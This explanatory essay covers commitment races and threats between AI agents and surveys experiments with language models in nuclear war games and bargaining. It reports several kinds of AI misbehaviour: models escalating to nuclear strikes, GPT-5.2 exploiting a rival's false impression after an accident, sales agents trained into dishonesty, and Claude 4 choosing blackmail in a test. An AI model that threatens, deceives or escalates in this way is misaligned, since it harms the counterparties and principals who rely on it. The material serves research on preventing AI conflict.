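| 2 days | 75% | 4% |
| 1 day | 100% | 8% |

A one-day delay in verifying commitments does little harm if the AIs take their time, but if both commit on the first day, they are certain to clash. Faster verification helps, though it would help less if it also led the AIs to commit sooner.

An AI, A, could promise to withdraw its demand if it found that another AI, B, had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would be enough. If B expects A to withdraw, B can demand 60 percent without promising to withdraw its own demand, and get it. Each AI can foresee the other doing this, so both may decide not to make the promise. More elaborate conditions might work better.

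### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, disputes the idea that agents would have to rush. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. An agent has to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, but it can think for as long as it likes before doing either. According to the post, the only two deadlines are the moment when the agent simulates the other side and the point at which it has used so much computing power on its decision that nobody else would have enough to simulate it. Two superintelligences at opposite ends of the universe could meet both deadlines without rushing.

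On this view, stories in which a very simple agent wins by committing instantly are misleading, because an agent that simple would have no power of its own. If a more intelligent agent had built it to be stubborn, others would treat the builder as the real bargaining party.

The post also proposes a way to keep a small misjudgement from becoming a disaster. Suppose two agents dividing a pie each commit to 51 percent without looking at the other's demand. Each takes half, then destroys whatever the other holds above 49 percent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. They finish with 47 percent each. Without the additional punishment, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk, because it would keep all 70 against a timid opponent and still have 49 against a firm one.

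Larger misjudgements lead to much larger losses under this rule. If two agents each demanded 60 percent, each would end up with 20 percent, which is still far better than a war that destroyed everything.

In a note of 13 April, the author conceded that an agent thinking about what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately and so learn of its threat too early, and put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception to its firm policy and yielding to anyone who became stubborn without being able to foresee the exception. Yielding to such an opponent avoids a fight without encouraging others to become stubborn, because the exception excludes anyone it could have influenced. But if agents add this exception, those that commit in ignorance win after all, so agents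 again have a reason to commit hastily.

One commenter argued that refusing a stubborn agent still discourages the decision to become stubborn, even though that decision has already been made. The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was now less certain that they would.

Even without the flaw, the argument is more convincing for distant superintelligences than for the first advanced systems on Earth. Rival companies and governments may develop these first systems within months of each other, and the systems could interact before anyone has had much time to think. Clifton and colleagues list strategic pressures in that early period among the main reasons AGIs might fight despite having better tools for avoiding conflict.

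### Would capable agents foresee the clash?

People can already see that hasty commitments are dangerous, so an agent more intelligent than people should see it too, and might also know how to respond. One common proposal, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands more often the more unfair they are.

Suppose an even split of 100 is fair, A demands 60, and a fight would leave both with nothing. If B accepts the demand slightly less than five times out of six, A averages slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for half. If each side would lose 950 in a fight, B needs to refuse only about 1 percent of the time to make demanding 60 worse for A than asking for half. When everyone knows that B does this, nobody who cares about consequences will commit to demanding 60 from B.

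Capable agents could also make better agreements than people can. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which two AGIs jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

Kokotajlo replies that an agent might make its most important commitments before it is wise enough to make them well. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or take most of a growing pot. Both would gain by passing many times, but each wants to take the money just before the other does, so the game may end very early. Similarly, all agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing sooner.

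He also considers a more dismissive objection, that an agent foolish enough to commit in haste would fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so be unable to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. The earlier calculation gives a reason to doubt it, since an agent that expected its rival to commit next week had good reason to hurry.

DiGiovanni's objection to the Fair Policy would apply even to agents that had thought for a long time. The policy prevents fights if nearly everyone adopts it with the same idea of fairness, or if other agents choose their own policies in response to it. But B adopts the policy so that A's demands can't push it around, and A may refuse to respond to B's policy for the same reason. If A has already bound itself to 60 and a fight leaves both with nothing, B's refusals deter nobody and reduce A's average to 50 and B's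 own to about 33.

DiGiovanni also does not expect all capable agents to settle on the same way of bargaining. The best method depends on which agents a system is likely to meet, and systems with different histories may have learned to expect different opponents. Two agents could accept the same decision theory and still disagree about what evidence matters or how to describe the problem they face.

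Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that greater intelligence doesn't make every task easier. A more capable AI gets better at beating people at Go, but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Similarly, more intelligent agents find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also more ingenious ways to take a little extra for themselves. An optimist has to assume that their ability to coordinate grows faster.

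The comparison with Go is a little too pessimistic. One player's win at Go is the other's loss, whereas both bargainers want to avoid a fight and can use their intelligence to do so. DiGiovanni himself expects intelligent agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks people who are nearly certain of this rely on arguments that don't support so much confidence.

### Updatelessness

Another response is that an agent with a good decision theory (a rule for choosing actions) doesn't need to bind itself in advance. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about the situation. Suppose someone who can predict your choices tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, however,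 a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. An updateless agent pays, even though it knows how the coin landed and never promised anything.

The same reasoning can protect an agent from threats. Suppose a target loses 30 if it gives in to a threat and 100 if it refuses. Threateners can tell which policy a target follows, and they threaten 80 percent of those who would give in but only 5 percent of those who would refuse. Targets who would give in then lose 24 on average, while those who would refuse lose 5. An updateless target refuses even after it has received a threat, when it would lose less by giving in.

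If this works, the agent has much less reason to hurry. It can study its rivals for as long as it likes and then do what its earlier self would have wanted. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a reply to Soto, writing that a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant, because updatelessness is the kind of thinking that prevents information from harming it.

Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn freely, and says the difficulty is deciding which information should affect its actions. An agent that adjusts its demand to what it learns about a rival can avoid a clash, but the rival may exploit this. Keeping the demand fixed makes the agent harder to exploit but prevents it from adjusting. Soto knows of no rule for choosing between these policies that works whatever an agent believes. The choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so agents with different initial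 beliefs may choose policies that clash.

DiGiovanni makes the same point with the game of Chicken. The two drivers were each 95 percent sure that the other would swerve. If each also thought that being known to adjust would encourage the other to go straight, their best policy was to go straight whatever happened. An ordinary driver would still swerve after seeing that the other car won't turn, but an updateless driver keeps following the policy. If both drivers are updateless, they crash even though both know that they will.

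Updatelessness does help with careless commitments. If one of Kokotajlo's AGIs had never considered the other's idea of fairness, a flexible version of updatelessness would let it do what a wiser version of its past self would have chosen. So the best-known example of a commitment race may be one of the easier cases. The problem is harder when an agent has considered the other's idea of fairness and still thinks it will do better by ignoring it.

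One participant in the discussion of Soto's post proposed a compromise in which agents ignore some of what they observe but always act on what they work out by reasoning. Thinking would then never be a disadvantage. Soto answered that this would work if everyone did it, but some agents might see an advantage in exploiting those that did.

Becoming updateless may itself be a risky commitment. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once. A few years before writing his post, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

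### Why threats are rare among people

AI systems might make and carry out ruinous threats more often than people do. Kokotajlo thinks people seldom do so partly because they can't commit themselves at will. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AGI might be able to bind itself by changing its code, and might find it much easier to convince others that it had. Some AGIs might also be harder to retaliate against than people are, or care less about their reputation because they don't expect to live among equals who would take advantage of weakness. Even among people, brutal threats and destructive fights do occur, especially where no government prevents them.

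The evidence for these predictions is mixed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) agrees that agents whose behaviour depends on each other's source code would have ways to commit that people lack. But such commitments are as hard to verify as any other disclosure of code, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that someone might change the code after an inspection. A system that can't prove its commitment gains much less by making one, though it may still make one if it doesn't realise that others won't believe it.

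An agent that can't break its commitments should also be more careful about making them, provided it understands beforehand that it can't back out. People can make rash vows partly because they can break them later.

### Which disputes are about facts?

Many of these disagreements depend on facts that researchers could investigate. An agent has a reason to race only if it expects others to yield, and experiments can measure how often a given AI system does. Engineers can estimate how long one system needs to verify another's commitments. Whether separately trained systems will share an idea of fairness depends on how training works. The simple learning agents that Stastny and colleagues tested did much worse with partners that followed a different principle, which is weak evidence against a shared idea of fairness.

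DiGiovanni argues that no neutral measure can settle whether a rational agent ought to be updateless, because each decision theory does well by its own standard of success. But which behaviour training and competition favour is a matter of fact. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, leaves the $1,000. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a common type of reinforcement learning can converge only on taking both boxes. So unless developers deliberately aim for updateless agents, training may not produce them, and AI systems may lack the protection against threats that being updateless would give.

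### Commitments that developers make

An AI system's intelligence does little to prevent clashing commitments if people made the commitment for it. A company could build a negotiating agent that never accepts less than a 60 percent share, or a government could give its systems a demand they have no authority to reduce. The people responsible may know little about bargaining theory and may not know what other developers have done.

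*An Economy of AI Agents* notes that market forces will shape the design of AI agents, and that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other people buy. Suppose a company sells an agent that always demands 60 percent, and every other agent accepts 40 if it must. This is the 60/40 game with no loss beyond the missed deal, so a stubborn agent earns its owner more than a flexible one as long as fewer than 20 percent of customers have one. If sales stop at 20 percent, 4 percent of all negotiations will fail because both sides have the stubborn agent, even though every buyer made a sensible purchase and the agents had nothing to decide.

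The same pattern that leads to a lost sale could appear where much more is at stake. DiGiovanni worries that people might build a poor policy into early AGIs, for instance by training them to follow the Fair Policy without a safeguard against agents that don't share it. An AGI that later understood the mistake might be unable to correct it.

Developers can also make a harmful commitment for good reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, so that it can't drift away from what people want. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal to make later threats less harmful. The company could have prevented this by letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it couldn't consult anyone. The Center thinks such an exception would add very little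 risk of misalignment, but the company would have to think of it before deploying the system. A blanket rule against early commitments could also do harm by delaying those that make conflict less destructive.

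## What language models do in simulated crises and bargaining

Researchers can observe AI systems making threats and misjudging rivals by having language models play hostile leaders, or buyers and sellers. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with war games among invented nations, in which most of the models escalated. Later experiments added accidents, let models act against what they had announced, and included rivals that remember earlier turns.

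### A crisis with accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran games in which two models each controlled a fictional nuclear power. Each pair from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced what it meant to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. Their options ran from complete surrender, through conventional fighting and nuclear threats, to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

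Payne also built in accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further than the model intended. When this happened, that model learned it was an accident, but its rival saw only the more aggressive action.

Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, largely because of the rules. If each nuclear-level action carries a 10 percent chance of an accident, a game with 13 such actions has a 75 percent chance of at least one. The models could have avoided accidents by keeping to conventional options, but at least one side went beyond them in every game.

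### Two wars by accident

A model reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to full nuclear war.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and the accident carried out the threat. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". GPT-5.2 had therefore already decided to inflict some harm, and the accident made that harm much larger.

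Payne takes these choices as evidence that GPT-5.2's training left it with a real reluctance to choose total war, even when it was about to lose. But stopping one step short is a weak safeguard if an accident can cause the last step, and it amounts to brinkmanship even if the model's reasoning doesn't treat it that way. With a 10 percent chance of an accident each time, a side that issues five final warnings runs a 41 percent risk of full nuclear war.

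The accidents also gave rivals a false impression, and the side that knew the truth didn't always want to correct it. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that Claude might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity. Gemini planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory. Claude once worried instead that an accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. So a misreading can persist even when one side knows about it, if that side gains from looking reckless.

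### Threats without concessions

Payne recorded how opponents responded to 268 nuclear-level actions. They de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after only 18 percent of those that reached the threshold for tactical nuclear strikes. To judge how much the nuclear moves themselves mattered, we would also need to know how often the models de-escalated after conventional moves.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the intensity of the fighting. Their mildest action, returning to the starting positions, made up about 7 percent of all choices.

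Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. Any territory one side gained came from the other, and no game could end in a settlement, so a model that made a concession would have lost territory without ending the crisis. A side could even win by launching a full nuclear strike, because the rules treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

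No settlement was on offer, so a model that kept fighting wasn't turning down a deal both sides would have preferred. The results are better evidence of how models misjudge each other than of whether they would refuse a reasonable settlement.

### The last turn before a deadline

Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games it played against other models and won six of the eight with a deadline. Its most aggressive action in open-ended games had a median of 175 on Payne's scale, which is nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900.

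GPT-5.2's rivals misread its restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude interpreted this as a possible sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

The last three turns of a game against Gemini went like this:

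| Turn | GPT-5.2 announced | GPT-5.2 chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1,000, after an accident |

On turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's actions had not matched its words, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. But this time GPT-5.2 had announced exactly what it meant to do. According to the paper's appendix, each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, so the warning couldn't have reached Gemini in time.

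Payne describes a similar failure in the other accidental war. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. The forecast was better than the outcome suggests, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which the accident turned into a war.

A rival's past restraint shows how it behaves when it can wait. A side about to lose everything on the next turn has much less reason to hold back, so its resolve can rise suddenly without any change in its character. All three models generally predicted each other fairly well, but when they underestimated a rival's next action, their average errors were large, between 135 and 179 points.

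### How much came from the set-up?

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Developers have since released newer models than any of the three.

The instructions also encouraged confrontation. Some described the model as the aggressor and warned that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited both as reasons to press its advantage. The profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated those words in its reasoning, though Payne presents Gemini's unpredictability as a strategy of its own.

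Payne replies to this kind of objection that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in either role. That is a good reason to think the profiles weren't the only influence, but it doesn't show how the same models would behave if their instructions praised compromise.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many separate questions instead of a few long games. The researchers, who work at the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country making the decision and some of the wording, then asked each of eight models every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

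In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis or conflict. It could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear option. Nearly all of these were threats, since no model recommended using nuclear weapons in as many as 2 percent of its answers.

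These models were much more willing to threaten than to strike, which would be sensible if the threats worked. The questions end before the other side responds, so they can't show what a model would do if its threat failed.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. In Payne's tournament it reached or passed the threshold for tactical nuclear strikes in 64 percent of its games. This differs from the other study's result partly because it counts games instead of answers. Games in the tournament averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28 percent of games that long. Payne's threshold also seems to count some actions that were only threats, because a strategic nuclear threat ranks above a tactical strike on the scale. The rest of the difference may come from the pressure of a long contest against an opponent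 that keeps escalating.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent on these questions, with full agreement on 25 percent. Gemini was the most consistent, with 72 percent, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

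This makes a model harder for a rival to judge. Suppose it would use nuclear weapons one time in a hundred in a given situation. Someone who ran that situation five times would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no nuclear use, and someone who ran it a hundred times would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. Yet a chance that small can determine a rival's best choice, as it did in the 60/40 game.

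The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences in the answers may be appropriate. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by between 4 and 8 percentage points when the prompt also said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic strike.

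Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what negotiators do. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The main benchmark would have recorded those models as simply cooperating or refusing, so it misses conditional offers, which are among the best ways to avoid a clash.

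Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models'. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

### Learning to haggle

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tests language models that bargain by exchanging messages when each has only part of the information. Another model, which has all of the information, rates how honest and how gullible they are.

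Training an agent to get better deals made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training both agents together produced aggressive bargaining rather than compromise, which favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents got.

A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the agents' combined payoff can fall only if they miss some worthwhile deals or make some bad ones. Each agent's training can therefore succeed by its own standard and still leave the pair worse off.

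In bargaining experiments, it can be hard to tell an offer from talk. An agent that mentions a price of $5,000 may be making an offer, asking a hypothetical question or quoting the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) solves this by having agents submit formal offers separately from their messages. It uses this method in 15,000 negotiations among five models, with each playing both buyer and seller against every model. Experiments on threats need a similar separation, because an agent that mentions a penalty hasn't necessarily committed itself to imposing it.

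### Agents under threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI agent responds to threats. In one example, a rival tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. She could instead threaten to burn $100, which would cost her the same and do Bob no harm. The researchers wanted the agent to respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to half of all ordinary threats but ignored threats to burn money, the rival would have reason to go back to threatening to run the advertisements.

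They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive harmless one, and compared four methods. The simplest was to explain the idea to the model and tell it to treat the two alike. The second was to fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model checked for a harmless threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and then decided how to respond to the rewritten version. The fourth followed the same steps but also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

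Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked much better than simple instructions. The three-step method runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision never receives the original threat. If it did, it might refuse more often on the grounds that nobody would get hurt.

The methods also had to avoid changing the agent's other behaviour. An agent with a strong aversion to burning money might start preventing it even where nobody has made a threat. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it passes on unchanged anything that isn't a harmless threat. Fine-tuning and simple instructions had strong unwanted effects on some models in some tests.

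The agents in these scenarios could only give in or refuse, and the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was old by 2026. The experiment shows that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but it doesn't test whether a rival would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

### Can models use commitments well?

In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents commitment devices. These made the agents cooperate more, but in complex games that changed over time, the agents used them less skilfully and gained less. A test closer to Schelling's problem would let two agents commit to incompatible demands, as participants in the 12-euro game could.

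Researchers have only begun to test whether models make rash commitments. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni plans to look for cases in which a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, or commits without first gathering relevant information that it has the time and tools to get. (Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.) The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to more realistic settings, including Payne's simulation. The agenda links to one preliminary example, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out next steps.

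A commenter on the version of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* posted on the forum LessWrong asked why tests of current AIs would reveal anything about the powerful ones that worry DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni answered that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones. That is a fair defence of the method, but the agenda says it is unclear how well the evidence will transfer. As models improve, they may stop making rash commitments that come from misunderstanding the situation, but they may still make those that come from expecting others to yield.

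### From games to deployed agents

No agent in these experiments negotiated for a real owner with something to lose. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that studies like Payne's concern a decision no government will hand to a machine. Its reasons are that leaders don't want to give up their most important power, opponents could try to manipulate the system's data, and nobody has fought the kind of nuclear war that could supply training examples. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for systems that would make nuclear decisions.

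In Payne's paper, at least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 95 percent of games. The commentary describes Payne's models as reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions.

Its main argument doesn't depend on that mistake, and Payne also says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The disagreement is over how much the models would influence leaders. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not let a machine's advice override their own judgement on a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may shape the assessments and options that reach those leaders. A president who makes every decision personally could still receive a poor estimate of an opponent's resolve that an analyst had produced with a language model.

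The commentary also warns of misjudgement. It says fabricated images have already misled heads of state, and that AI capabilities are harder to count than ships or missiles. Manoeuvrable missiles guided with the help of AI, it warns, could cut the time for deciding how to respond to an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A government would then have less time to discover that an alarm was false, even if no AI system were involved in deciding the response.

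Test results don't show how often deployed agents would misbehave. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may act differently from the basic versions they tested. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, urges similar caution about failures it found by deliberately searching for them, because it often tailored the scenarios to particular models. It says one must also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

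In a May 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 had chosen blackmail in a test scenario. One possible explanation it considered was that the model's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The case shows that a model can make a threat in a test, but not how often deployed models make threats or whether they would carry them out.

The bargaining experiments may be more informative about ordinary commerce than the war games. A company has reason to train its sales agent to get better deals, and this kind of training made agents less honest in *Used Car Salesbots?*. If its customers train their buying agents the same way, both sides could lose sales that they would have made with untrained agents.

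## Ways to prevent a clash or limit its damage

Some remedies are meant to stop two parties from binding themselves to incompatible demands, and others to reduce the harm when they do. Disclosing resolve helps when one side doesn't know how far the other will go, and generosity helps after a misread move. Neither settles a dispute between two parties that know all the facts and both want the larger share.

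### Promises with conditions

A conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. The simplest one for preventing a clash is a promise to withdraw a high demand if the other party has also made a high demand. In the 60/40 game, suppose both parties demand 60 and decide only whether to add this promise. If both add it, they drop to 40 and split the remaining 20, so each gets 50. If only A adds it, A gets 40 and B gets 60, and if neither adds it, they fight.

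These payoffs are the same as in the original game, with "promise to withdraw" replacing "demand 40". A party that expects the other to promise gains 10 by not promising, so DiGiovanni doubts that such promises would prevent clashes.

The parties could instead agree on a fallback procedure to use if their demands clash. They are more likely to accept one that is worse than a settlement but better than a fight, such as giving each party 40 and letting the other 20 go to waste. If the fallback were an even split, either party could get 50 by provoking a clash. Agreeing to it would amount to agreeing on an even split from the start, which a party that hopes for 60 won't do.

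### A delay before commitments bind

A protocol called Boomerang gives the parties time to discover a clash before it becomes final. They register their commitments with a system they all recognise, such as an international body or a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers). Each commitment stays tentative for a fixed time, during which its maker can withdraw it. Before the time runs out, the maker submits a final decision, which stays secret until the deadline. The secrecy prevents a party from ending the waiting period early by proving that it will never withdraw. A party can make its decision depend on another's only if its own deadline comes later.

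Suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver's payoff is −100 for a crash, −20 for swerving, and 10 for going straight while the other swerves. Alice commits to going straight. A second later Bob does the same, because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. If each has one minute to withdraw before the commitment becomes binding, they both discover the clash in time. Bob's deadline is a second after Alice's, so he can wait to see whether she withdraws, and withdraw himself if she doesn't. She expects this and keeps her commitment, so Bob withdraws and they don't crash.

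Alice and Bob can both improve on this result if an additional rule lets her make her decision depend on his later one. Bob offers to stop his car if Alice stops hers, to pay her 1, and to declare in public that she is the braver driver. The offer is worth 11 to her and −1 to him, and both prefer it to the earlier result. Without the additional rule, she couldn't rely on the offer, because Bob's new commitment becomes final after hers.

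Boomerang still leaves a race, because whoever registers first has the advantage. Being first is worth 10 instead of −20, so each driver would give up as much as 30 to be first. The protocol is meant to confine the race to the beginning, where losing by a second no longer causes a crash. But parties may still register demands they haven't thought through, and Bob might go straight anyway to earn a reputation for ruthlessness. Parties could also bind themselves elsewhere, or pay a trusted go-between to guarantee their decision before the deadline.

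Whoever runs the register could sell the first place in it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe a similar problem on existing blockchains, where the operators who order transactions can see the waiting ones and insert their own just before or after them. They also warn that an agent might disrupt the network to stop rivals' commitments from arriving. If powerful AI systems settled their disputes through such a register, they would have a strong incentive to corrupt it.

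### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, the Fair Policy, works without a register. A party that follows it refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable for the other side. The table shows the results for both sides when A and B have 10 to divide, B thinks 5 each is fair, and they get nothing if they disagree.

| A keeps | B accepts slightly less often than | A's average is just under | B's average is about |
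|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 |

If A tries to keep *x*, B accepts with a probability just under 5/*x*. If A would also lose *L* after a refusal, the limit becomes

(5 + *L*) / (*x* + *L*),

so B can deter A with fewer refusals when a fight would do more damage.

B could also deter greed by refusing every unfair offer, but then two parties with different ideas of fairness would always fight. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the chance of a fight depends on how much those ideas differ. If A sincerely believes its fair share is 5.5, B will accept about 91 percent of the time. If A would also lose 95 in a fight, B will accept about 99.5 percent of the time.

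Conflict becomes occasional instead of certain, but a refusal still leads to the full damage when it happens.

### Making a clash less harmful

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. To find one, bargainers usually have to predict how their bargaining would otherwise end. If two bargainers each expect to get 60 out of 100, no split will look like an improvement to both.

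*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave each at least as well off, whatever the result would have been without the change. There is therefore no need to predict that result.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or give it up, and can send troops in either case. Sending troops is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions will send them. If both also demand the desert, there is a devastating war.

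The two governments could agree to change their commissions' instructions. The new instructions would bar each commission from sending troops but still let it demand the desert by sending its country's leader. They would also require each commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as a war. A government might ensure this by cutting its commission's pay as much as it would after a real war.

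The commissions now face the same decision as before, so each demands the desert or yields just as it would have. But if both demand it, two leaders meet there instead of two armies. The penalty is essential, because commissions that expected a clash to be harmless would have no reason to yield. Each government's instructions also have to depend on the other's, or one government could send troops against an unarmed rival.

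Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem reasonable. It may be harder to ensure that a commission fears a pretend war as much as a real one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that deciding whether a game has this kind of improvement is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

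### Giving threats a harmless target

An agent can apply the same idea to threats by adopting a surrogate goal. It starts to care about something harmless that didn't matter to it before, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. If all goes well, anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten to make the sphere. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

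The threatener has to prefer the harmless threat. Suppose B wants 30 points from A and can threaten to destroy something A values. If B carried out this threat, A would lose 100 points and B would lose 10. If A gives in half the time, the threat is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 points to B.

A now adopts the surrogate goal. B would lose 9 by making the sphere, and A is as likely to give in to this threat as to the old one. B therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 9 = 10.5 from threatening to make the sphere, so B switches to that threat. B has hardly any reason to ask for more than 30, because A doesn't give in more readily than before. A refuses half the time, and B then makes a useless sphere.

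Measured by its original goals, A's average loss falls from 65 (half of 30 plus half of 100) to 15. B also does slightly better, even though A is no harder to threaten.

B may also doubt that A cares about the sphere. If B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is pretending and would ignore the threat, it expects A to give in only 45 percent of the time. The harmless threat is then worth about 8.6 to B, less than the ordinary one. DiGiovanni suggests that a target could compensate threateners for this risk. A might respond to a harmless threat as it would to an ordinary one, even if B would lose only 6 by carrying out the harmless threat and 10 by carrying out the ordinary one. The harmless threat would then be worth 10.2 to B.

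But B is in a stronger position if it loses less by carrying out its threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) uses Nash's bargaining solution to calculate how much more A then pays. Under that solution, if B is certain to carry out its threat, A pays half the difference between A's loss and B's. If A would lose 100, it pays 45 when B would lose 10, and 47 when B would lose 6. A may also find it hard to choose how much B should lose by carrying out the harmless threat, because B may know its own losses better than A does, an obstacle that *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* discusses. If B would lose too much, it won't use the harmless threat, and if it would lose too little, A pays more than it needs to.

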